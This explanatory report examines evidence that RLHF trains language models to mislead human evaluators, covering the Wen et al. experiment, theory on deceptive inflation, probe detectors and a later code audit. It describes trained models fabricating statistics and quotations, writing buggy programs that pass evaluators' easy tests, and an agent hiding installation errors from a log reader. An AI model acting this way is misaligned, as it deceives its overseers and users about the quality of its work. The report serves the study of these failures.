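# Evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to mislead evaluators

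## How training on human approval could reward misleading answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots, to produce outputs that people rate highly. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. But people sometimes approve of wrong answers. When evaluators can't tell whether an answer is correct, they rate a convincing error as highly as a correct answer, so training may make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, named this outcome "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry, because it results from ordinary training by developers who don't want a misleading model.

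### From human judgments to a reward

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. An evaluator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. Next, the language model (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human evaluators at this stage because training needs far more scores than people could affordably supply.

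The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means that the person picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Training the policy then comes down to maximizing a single quantity, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write in this form:

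average reward − (1/β) × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values. A larger β allows the policy to move further to increase its reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint tends to produce bad answers that score well.

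No step in this recipe checks whether an answer is true. Lambert notes that the answer an evaluator chooses is often incorrect; it only has to seem better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Evaluators may also hold their preferences weakly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people recruited online compare pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice in 91% of these trials, and some praised details of the text they had just rejected. In a separate test, Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset at random, and a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by less than one percentage point, which a developer could easily miss.

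Consistent evaluator errors are more dangerous than random ones, which add noise to the reward without pushing the policy in any particular direction. If evaluators regularly favor flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, a reward model can learn the same preference and pass it on to the policy. Wen and colleagues list all three tendencies as documented weaknesses of human evaluators.

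Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Human approval does not affect that score, so the worry about misleading answers applies to tasks that are still scored by a person or by a model trained to imitate human judgment.

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that the word "reward" tends to blur:

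- The oracle reward, R*, is what the developer truly wants, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it usually takes several experts without a time limit, so it is too expensive to use at scale.
- The human reward, R^human, is the rating that an individual person gives, typically under time pressure.
- The proxy reward, R^train, is the automatic score that the policy trains on. It is usually a reward model's prediction of the human rating.

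When a model gives the date of a treaty, R* depends on whether the date is right, R^human on whether a rater with three minutes thinks it is right, and R^train on whether another model predicts that such a rater would think so. Training directly optimizes R^train. Researchers call it reward hacking when this score rises but the answers don't improve.

### Four numbers behind an approval rate

Some simple bookkeeping shows what a rise in approval can and can't mean. Suppose that evaluators mark every answer as correct or incorrect, and that a trustworthy answer key, the gold label, exists for checking them afterwards. Let p be the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept, known as the false positive rate. The approval rate A, the share of all answers that evaluators accept, is then

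A = p·t + (1 − p)·f

and the evaluation error rate E, the share of all answers that they misjudge, is

E = p·(1 − t) + (1 − p)·f

The first formula is old and holds for any fallible test, including medical ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and applies it to AI models that grade other models.

An increase in any of the three numbers on the equation's right-hand side can raise approval, but only an increase in p makes the model more accurate. In the invented figures below, the model starts out right half the time, and evaluators accept 75% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval then rises from 57.5% to 70% in three different ways.

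| | p | t | f | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.325 |
| The model gets more answers right | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Evaluators recognize every right answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

A developer who looks only at approval sees the same success in the last three rows. In the bottom row, the model's accuracy is unchanged, but its evaluators misjudge 45% of its answers, up from 32.5%.

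If the evaluators' error rates stayed constant, a developer who knew them could calculate the model's accuracy from its approval rate. Solving the approval formula for accuracy gives p = (A − f)/(t − f), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Suppose the developer measures t and f carefully before training and uses those values afterwards. The estimated accuracy is (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.75 − 0.40), or about 86%, for a model that is still right half the time. The correction fails because training has changed f, which a developer can discover only by measuring f again on the new model's outputs.

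The formula also shows when misleading answers are rewarded most. With t and f fixed, each extra point of accuracy adds t − f points of approval. That gain is 0.35 at the starting point and 0.10 in the bottom row, so once wrong answers have become convincing, correcting them raises approval much less. Raising f by a point adds 1 − p points of approval, a gain that is largest on tasks where the model is mostly wrong.

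However, f can rise even if the model doesn't argue more persuasively. If training fixes the easy mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, so f will go up. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing their false positive rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. As a result, their published rates don't fit the identity for A exactly, since it uses f over all wrong answers.

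### An evaluator who sees only the log

The bookkeeping shows that approval can rise through f, but not whether training would favor that route. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that it sometimes must. They consider a policy that acts in some environment, such as a user's computer, while the evaluator sees only part of what happens. From that partial view, the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and scores the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the scores as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it then favors the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the one that performs best.

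Their small example is a software installation. An AI agent has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its graphics chips. The agent can run the command normally, so that any error shows up in the log, or add a few characters that suppress error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. In total, a working installation is worth 11, stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, one less, because the user dislikes having errors hidden.

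Suppose the installation works half the time. Running the command normally is then worth 3.5 on average (the mean of 11 and −4), and the evaluator also estimates 3.5 because the log shows everything. Suppressing errors is worth 3.0 (the mean of 11 and −5). But when a suppressed installation fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, so the evaluator has to guess what happened. A fairly suspicious evaluator might think it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (−5) or never tried (1), and so value the silent log at −2. The evaluator would then estimate that suppressing errors is worth 4.5 (the mean of 11 and −2) and score it above running the command normally, even though it is the worse policy.

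With these values, a moderately suspicious evaluator would still favor hiding errors, because honest logging scores higher only if the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above five in six. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example with a synthetic evaluator, RLHF did produce the policy that hides errors. Building the evaluator's exact beliefs into the learning algorithm led to the best policy in three of the four settings they tried, but not in this one, where the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine how bad hiding errors was.

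The general result compares the truly best policy with the one RLHF favors, assuming that neither is optimal by the other's standard. The favored policy looks better but does worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals overestimation, the average amount by which a policy's work looks better than it is, minus underestimation, the average amount by which it looks worse. The favored policy must therefore have more overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or less underestimation achieved by giving up real value, which they call overjustification, or both. A doctoral student overjustifies, for example, by spending the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done and leaving no time to plan the next step.

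When answers are simply right or wrong, overestimation is (1 − p)·f and underestimation is p·(1 − t), in the notation above. Their sum is E, and overestimation minus underestimation is A − p, the amount by which approval exceeds accuracy. In the invented example, making wrong answers more convincing raises overestimation from 0.20 to 0.325 and leaves underestimation at 0.125.

The proof needs some strong assumptions. The evaluator's observations must follow deterministically from what happened, and the theorem describes the best possible policy under the learned reward, which real training may never reach. The proof also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the policy's habits. Someone who knew that this agent always suppresses errors would read a silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows the policy exactly. They regard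 that case as unrealistic, but evaluators who work with one model for months might learn some of its habits.

The theorem also concerns evaluators who are missing information. It does not formally cover a person who has the full text but only three minutes to read it, even if that person overlooks just as much in practice. A policy counts as "deceptive" here if the evaluator's overestimate grows while the policy's apparent performance improves, regardless of motive.

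### From an incentive to a misled person

The statement that RLHF teaches models to mislead people contains three claims: that training creates an incentive to mislead, that models learn to mislead as a result, and that real people are then misled. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the others.

Training creates an incentive to mislead if some misleading answers earn more reward than honest ones would. The installation example shows that this can happen, and a researcher can check whether it happens with a particular reward model by comparing the scores for misleading and honest answers.

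Whether training acts on the incentive also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues wrote about sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, but their theorem covers any behavior measurable in an answer. In the ideal solution to the training objective, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a weight, e^(β·r), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average weight than those that don't.

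As another invented example, suppose 20% of a model's answers cite made-up evidence, and those answers carry an average weight of 2, compared with 1 for the rest. Their share after training is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. If the starting model never makes up evidence, the share stays at zero, however well such answers would have scored.

Under strong optimization pressure, a few misleading answers with extremely high scores can make misleading answers more common even if they score worse on average, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. A reward model that looks sound on typical answers may therefore still encourage misleading ones. The formula gives a reason to test trained models, but it can't replace testing because practical algorithms only approximate the ideal solution.

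Wen and colleagues point out that the policy is trained on a proxy for human judgment, not on the ratings that human evaluators later give, so a trick that works on the proxy must also work on people to mislead them. Often it doesn't. One summarization system, trained on an automatic score called ROUGE, scored highly with summaries that were barely readable. That is reward hacking, but any reader can see the problem and reject the output. A trick is more likely to work on people if it exploits a weakness the reward model has copied from its evaluators, such as a preference for confident rhetoric.

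Testing this claim requires human evaluators and a reliable label for whether each output is correct. The evaluators must judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which are which. Researchers then use the labels to check whether the evaluators make more mistakes on the outputs from after training. Wen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on question answering and programming.

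Other experiments test how well people resist arguments for a wrong answer, without involving RLHF. In consultancy, one adviser argues to a judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides without hearing an opposing adviser. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In consultancy experiments, the experimenter assigns the answers, so p is 0.5 by design, and the share of wrong answers that judges accept directly measures f. A high f means that convincing errors can win approval. Only a comparison before and after training can show whether RLHF would lead a model to produce them.

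## The 2024 experiment in which approval rose and correctness did not

Wen and colleagues tested two small language models before and after RLHF, one answering questions about long texts and the other writing short programs. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. Wen and colleagues released the paper in September 2024 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the training set-up may account for much of the effect.

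The "U" in U-Sophistry stands for "unintended", which separates this experiment from earlier work on misleading models. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested people's resistance to deception using a model they had told to deceive subtly. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a "sleeper agent", a model that writes vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Denison and colleagues designed flawed rewards that steered a model toward known kinds of misbehavior. Wen and colleagues call all of this intended sophistry, because the researchers induced the misbehavior through the prompt, the training data or the reward and hoped their findings would carry over to ordinary models. They count sophistry as unintended only if nobody designed any of these to produce it and it fools real people, not just an automatic score.

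### The tasks and the rewards

Both tasks have an answer key that doesn't depend on the evaluators. For reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions about stories and magazine articles averaging 5,159 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words. People who had read the whole text without a time limit supplied the gold labels. Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four options, the correct answer and the wrong option that those readers had most often named as the best distractor. The model picks one and writes an argument for it. The evaluator sees both the choice and the argument, but only the choice counts toward correctness.

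The policy was Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier experiment on debate, so that it knew the format. They then trained it with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, in two separate runs with different reward models:

- The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question. The judges in that earlier study had no time limit, and either a person or GPT-4 had written the arguments.
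- The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one. Developers widely used such votes to rank their models.

The general reward matters more for the claim that ordinary training is enough to teach models to mislead evaluators, because the people whose votes it was based on were not judging reading comprehension and took no part in the experiment.

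The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and an average of 34 unit tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The policy, Deepseek-Coder-7B, first learned to imitate 2,148 reference solutions and was then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

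Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model for the programming task, so they designed a reward that imitated how evaluators checked programs. In a pilot study, their evaluators mostly judged a program by trying it on a few easy inputs. They wrote 2.4 tests per program on average and avoided large numbers and complicated strings. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

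The two-test reward predicted an evaluator's verdict about as well as a second evaluator's verdict did, and better than the program's true correctness did. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators judging the same program and 0.49 for true correctness.

The programming run is RLHF only in a loose sense, since its training used no human preferences. It simulates an evaluator who tests too little. This evaluator accepts every correct program (t = 1 in the approval formula) and errs only by accepting wrong programs that handle the easy cases. The run closely resembles training on verifiable rewards with too few tests, so automatic checking wouldn't by itself remove the problem.

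### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers through Upwork as evaluators for the reading task. All were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluated ten practice arguments, and the researchers dismissed those who were very inaccurate or agreed with the model blindly, which left 35. For the programming task they recruited 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience, and kept ten. They dropped candidates who wrote careless tests or submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's writing. They also disabled copying so that evaluators couldn't paste a program into a chatbot.

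Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes to examine the question, the passage, both answer options and the model's argument. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes to examine the problem and the program, which they could run on any input. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval and everything else, including "unsure", as rejection. An evaluator who was unsure about a wrong answer therefore counted as having judged it correctly. If a better argument moved that person from "unsure" to 75%, the result changed from a correct judgment to a false positive, even though the person had never spotted the mistake.

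The pay rewarded accuracy but distorted the confidence levels. A reading judgment earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. The programming scale was more elaborate:

| Programming verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as true probabilities. The warning is justified, because claiming certainty pays best on average however weak the evaluator's opinion is. An evaluator with no idea whether a program works earns an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure".

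### What changed after training

Approval rose in all three runs. Correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points in the run with the Chatbot Arena reward and barely changed in the other two.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
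| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in false positives as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. Those are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong output. (The two reading columns start from different figures even though the starting model is the same, probably because the sample of questions depended on which ones the trained model got right.)

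Evaluators can err by accepting a wrong answer (overestimation) or rejecting a right one (underestimation). As shares of all answers, the two add up to the error rate, and overestimation minus underestimation equals approval minus accuracy. In the Chatbot Arena run, the error rate rose by 7.4 points and approval minus accuracy by 11.2, so the extra mistakes came from overestimation, which rose by 9.3 points while underestimation fell by 1.9.

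In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4. Correctness barely changed, so almost all of the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs.

In the run with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. If correctness stayed about level, evaluators must also have rejected more right answers, around five more in every hundred outputs. This is odd, because a model that had only become more persuasive should have won more approval for its right answers too. If about half of the model's answers were right, an error rate of 58.5% means that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, by 17 percentage points. In that case, a more accurate model would have earned less approval from these evaluators. It is unclear why they became less likely to accept right answers.

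The reading evaluators were close to guessing even before RLHF. They were wrong 42.9% and 40.8% of the time, while random guessing between the two options would have been wrong half the time. The questions were answerable. Pang and colleagues found that a majority vote of three readers without a time limit matched the gold label on 93.5% of questions, with all four options to choose from. They estimated that workers in the untimed task spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have had to read about 1,300 words a minute, around five times the ordinary rate, to finish an average passage in three minutes.

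In practice, such an evaluator can search the passage for a phrase or two and must rely on the model's argument for the rest. This limit doesn't explain the rise in false positives, since it applied both before and after training. But the reading results do come from people who depended heavily on the model they were judging. The programming evaluators were more accurate to begin with, with 68.7% of their verdicts right, and could test any claim by running the code. Their false positive rate also rose, though from a lower level and by less.

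For each comparison, Wen and colleagues used a modest sample of 250 questions. Of these, 200 were split equally between questions that both versions of the model got right and questions that both got wrong, and 50 were questions that only one version got right. They then reweighted the answers to estimate approval, correctness and error rates for typical questions. The false positive rates use only the 100 or so questions that both versions got wrong. With one judgment per question, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about seven points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the true increases could plausibly be ten points higher or lower.

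In the reading task, evaluators were also more confident in their mistakes after RLHF, giving more wrong answers 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that their programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. Given how the programmers were paid, this hesitation would have reduced their earnings.

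### Checks and a control

A few unusually gullible evaluators could have produced these averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two versions of the model. It was higher after training for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific run, 76% in the Chatbot Arena run and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests of whether the average increase per person could be zero gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming figure is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, as one might expect with ten people. Still, error rates would move in the same direction for nine of ten people by chance only about 2% of the time.

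In the programming task, evaluators did not put less effort into checking programs produced after training. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540 for programs produced before training) and wrote slightly more tests, which also differed more from one another. The evidence is weaker for the reading task, because evaluators used the full three minutes allowed for both versions, so a difference in effort would not show up in the time spent.

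In the most informative check, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding the reading model only for correct choices and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the flawed rewards. This means reinforcement learning by itself doesn't make a model's errors this convincing.

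The programming half of this control is easier to interpret because its two rewards differ only in the number of tests a program must pass. This suggests that the missing tests caused the difference in outcome. Evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In the reading half, unlike the old rewards, the new one was accurate and ignored the argument. The model's explanations stayed unconvincing because improving them earned no reward, and many evaluators answered "unsure", which never counts as a false positive. The control therefore can't rule out that an accurate reward that also scored the argument would have produced persuasive errors too.

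Wen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested two domains, and they expect but haven't shown that the findings extend to open-ended questions and practical software engineering. They didn't vary the evaluators' ability, so the study doesn't show how more capable people, including experts, would fare. Evaluators could only mark an output as right or wrong, and they might be harder to mislead if they gave more detailed feedback, for instance on each part of an answer.

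### How the arguments persuaded readers

Evaluators had to write down a reason for each judgment, and Wen and colleagues used these to work out what had convinced them. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The correct answer was that this could improve publications overall, but both the starting model and the trained model chose the other option, that publishers' funds would increase. The starting model gave a loose argument about saved subscription money. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with researchers' names and their estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as the reason.

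Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. Even genuine statistics would not have supported the argument, because a gain to a national economy has no bearing on whether publishers receive more money. An evaluator could therefore have rejected the argument without checking the numbers.

The starting model also fabricated evidence. Evaluators often found its fabrications irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's seemed to fit the answer. The examples therefore support the claim that RLHF made fabrication more effective, but they don't show whether it also made fabrication more common. In other cases, the trained model selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, which is harder to catch because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it.

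The starting model also contradicted itself, which made its errors easier to catch. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model usually stuck to its choice. That consistency would be an improvement if the answer were right, but in a wrong answer it removes one of the few signs of error that a reader can spot without knowing the passage.

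Some arguments were laid out like proofs but had a gap in the reasoning. One question asked how "hybrid" open-access journals, which contain both free and subscriber-only articles, differ from full ones. The starting model and the trained model both chose the wrong option, that hybrids follow "green" practices and full journals "gold" ones. The starting model wrote that hybrids are a mix of gold and green, and the evaluator objected that a mix of the two can't be what distinguishes hybrids from full journals. The trained model argued that hybrids are green because they let authors pay to make an article free, and that full journals are gold because they only let authors pay to make an article free. The evaluator found this logic reasonable, although it used the same fact, that authors pay a fee, to justify opposite labels.

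### A program that passed its reviewer's tests

In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs tended to pass the tests evaluators wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. Evaluators made up these tests on the spot, so the training never included them. But rewarding the model in training for passing the two simplest tests favors programs that handle simple inputs, which are the kind evaluators tried.

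Two wrong programs for the same problem show how approval can rise when correctness does not. The problem gives a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and a series of queries. Each query names a range of positions, such as 2 to 5. The program must print 1 if the list can be rearranged so that the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is 1 exactly when the range has an even length and the list contains enough 1s and enough −1s to fill half of it each.

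The starting model's program sorts the list and passes each query to a function called "check". The function accepts the query if the numbers at the two ends of the queried stretch add up to zero, and it ignores the numbers in between. For the list −1, 1, 1 and the stretch 1 to 3, the program prints 1, although three numbers that are each 1 or −1 can never add up to zero. An evaluator can find this mistake just by reading the function. The program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests.

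The trained model's program has no separate functions. It sorts the queries by where they end, keeps a running total of the list and, inside nested loops, compares that total with a single number from the list. It does not account for rearrangements. It also updates a counter that it never uses, prints its answers in sorted order instead of the original query order, and gives 0 for any stretch that reaches the end of the list. It passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests, less than half as many as the other program.

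The program still passed every test its evaluator wrote. The code was hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on testing and put extra work into it. A tiny test would have exposed the flaw. For the list 1, −1 and the stretch 1 to 2, the right answer is 1, but the program prints 0. A test whose right answer is 0 can't expose the flaw, and a tester in a hurry may not think about what the right answers are for the chosen inputs.

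A second program written by the trained model shows how incorrect code can pass small tests. The task was to decide whether two parallel lines can cover a set of points, with each line passing through at least one of them. The program begins by answering "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points, which is wrong if all three lie on a single line. It passed all three of its evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the hidden ones. The starting model's program passed 58.1% of the hidden tests, and its clear structure let the evaluator see that it had missed a case.

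In other pairs, the trained model's program passed more of the hidden tests than the starting model's. On a problem about counting words, the starting model's program passed none of them and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The trained model's program also passed four tests by an evaluator, who became fully confident in it. On a problem about winter tires, the pass rate rose from 34.2% to 44.7%. Both trained programs still counted as incorrect because a program had to pass every hidden test to count as correct. Some of the added approval may therefore reflect real progress on easy inputs. The evaluator's verdict is still wrong for a user who needs a working program, but a model that fixes the bugs people look for can also be described as getting better at misleading them.

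The same ambiguity affects the finding that the trained model wrote less code that would crash in unusual cases, for instance by reading past the end of a list. Evaluators often looked for such code first. A program can lose its obvious bugs and still be wrong because of subtle ones, so comparing only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

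Less readable code is harder to describe as progress. Among the incorrect programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. The reward didn't account for readability, so this style must be a side effect of something else in the training, which the experiment doesn't isolate.

When a model exploits a metric, developers usually find out by reading a few of its outputs. Wen and colleagues doubt that spot-checking would work here, because a developer who checks an answer is also a human evaluator, often with less time than the evaluators in their study had.

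### A detector that did not carry over

Errors that people miss might be detectable with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to estimate whether an output is bad. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had built one for the sleeper agent. They recorded the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference as a detector. It distinguished the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance.

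Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model. They replaced the simple difference with a small neural network, searched over training settings and layers of the model, and reported the best result, which was still little better than chance. They conclude that a method's success at detecting intended sophistry poorly predicts whether it will detect the unintended kind.

The earlier probe had an easier task because a sleeper agent has two modes of behavior and a trigger that switches between them, so the probe only has to recognize the mode. The RLHF model has no such switch. It may produce wrong programs by much the same process as right ones, in which case there is no distinct signal for a deception probe to detect.

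But a probe can fail even when the activations contain a trace of the error. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this with Tülu-3-8B, an open model that sometimes invents references. A probe trained on general true and false statements separated new ones with an AUROC of 94.7%, but it scored 43.4% on the model's citations, no better than probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. The same type of probe, trained instead on real and invented citations, scored 88.6% on citations from other questions.

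The general probe failed because it didn't transfer to citations, even though the activations contained a usable signal. Naboulsi cites Wen and colleagues' result as a parallel failure of transfer. The signal shows only that invented citations leave a recognizable pattern, not that the model knows a citation is fake. The corresponding test for the RLHF model would be to train a probe on the model's own right and wrong programs and try it on problems the probe hasn't seen.

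## What an audit of the 2024 experiment's code found

The audit grew out of an attempt by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll to extend the 2024 experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They began by re-running the original code. Fluri started the work in 2024 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Chandna later led the experiments. They published their findings on December 1, 2025, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, about a year after first contacting the original paper's lead author. Another version appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the conference that had accepted the original paper.

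They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. Carroll had helped to study that kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). But they dispute that the 2024 experiment used ordinary RLHF, and therefore that we can learn much about ordinary RLHF from its numbers.

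### A model that kept giving the same letter

The first re-run, on the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, matched the published result that reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others, and Chandna and colleagues couldn't fix this. The fine-tuned starting model that came with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time, which the original team hadn't known.

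A model that answers B to almost every question isn't using the story to choose. (It is less clear whether the models shown to the human evaluators had the same habit. The examples that Wen and colleagues published include trained models defending A on some questions and B on others, but these could come from different runs.)

Chandna and colleagues also found that the code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable, because Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, but that limit is more than eight times the length the code allowed.

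To estimate how many questions the shortening had made unanswerable, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with both the full and the shortened story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer it. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These are a model's judgments, but GPT-4o seems to have been capable of making them, since it correctly answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions from the full stories.

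These shares put a rough ceiling on accuracy. A policy that answered every settled question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time on the training questions (0.114 + 0.886 × 0.5). The original starting model was right about 52% of the time, so careful reading could have added only about four percentage points. The finding that correctness failed to rise is therefore much weaker evidence.

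The ceiling is approximate, because GPT-4o checked whether the shortened text settled the answer beyond doubt, and a text that doesn't can still make one option likelier. In the control run where Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct choices, reading accuracy improved, and they mention no change to the inputs. So there was probably still something to learn from the openings of the stories or the wording of the options.

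### Why the missing text favored persuasion

The reward models didn't receive the story at all. Their input was the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument.

The task-specific reward model learned from people who couldn't read the whole story either, but who could hear opposing advisers or question an adviser, depending on the protocol. They also had a tool that marked quotations matching the story word for word. The reward model had neither the advisers nor the tool, so it couldn't distinguish an invented quotation from a genuine one. It could still learn which arguments sounded like those that had accompanied correct answers.

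The Chatbot Arena run had a different fault. Its reward model learned from complete prompts, which the voters had written themselves. But when the code used that model to train the policy, the model had to score answers about a story missing from its input. Even a reward model that imitated the voters' judgment perfectly couldn't have reliably rewarded correct answers without the story.

The approval formula from earlier, A = p·t + (1 − p)·f, shows the combined effect of the two faults. If the policy can only guess, its accuracy p stays near 0.5 however long it trains, so approval can rise only through t, the share of right answers accepted, or f, the share of wrong answers accepted. Raising t alone would require distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and neither the policy nor the reward model had enough information to do that. Arguing more convincingly raises both t and f. The main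 way for training to increase the reward was therefore to make every answer sound right, including the roughly half that were wrong.

The required format added to the problem because each output had to pick an option and argue for it, and a policy given a tenth of the story often had no evidence for its pick. An invented quotation could raise the reward, since the reward model had no text to check it against, while an admission that evidence was missing could not.

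Truncation was less severe in the programming task. The code allowed 768 tokens and reserved 384 for the program, leaving 384 for the problem. About 30% of the problem descriptions are longer than that. (The audit's summary gives about 35% for whole prompts, which also contain tests.) Cutting off the end of a description may remove a special case or the required output format from the policy's input.

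Chandna and colleagues suggest two ways these limits could have made programs harder to read. A program that runs past 384 tokens gets cut off and probably fails its tests, which favors dense code. When text describing the requirements is missing, a policy might also write complicated code to cover what that text could have included. Either would help explain why the trained model's code is less readable, which the two-test reward alone doesn't explain. But nobody has tested either idea, and the auditors would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits accounted for most of the effect in programming.

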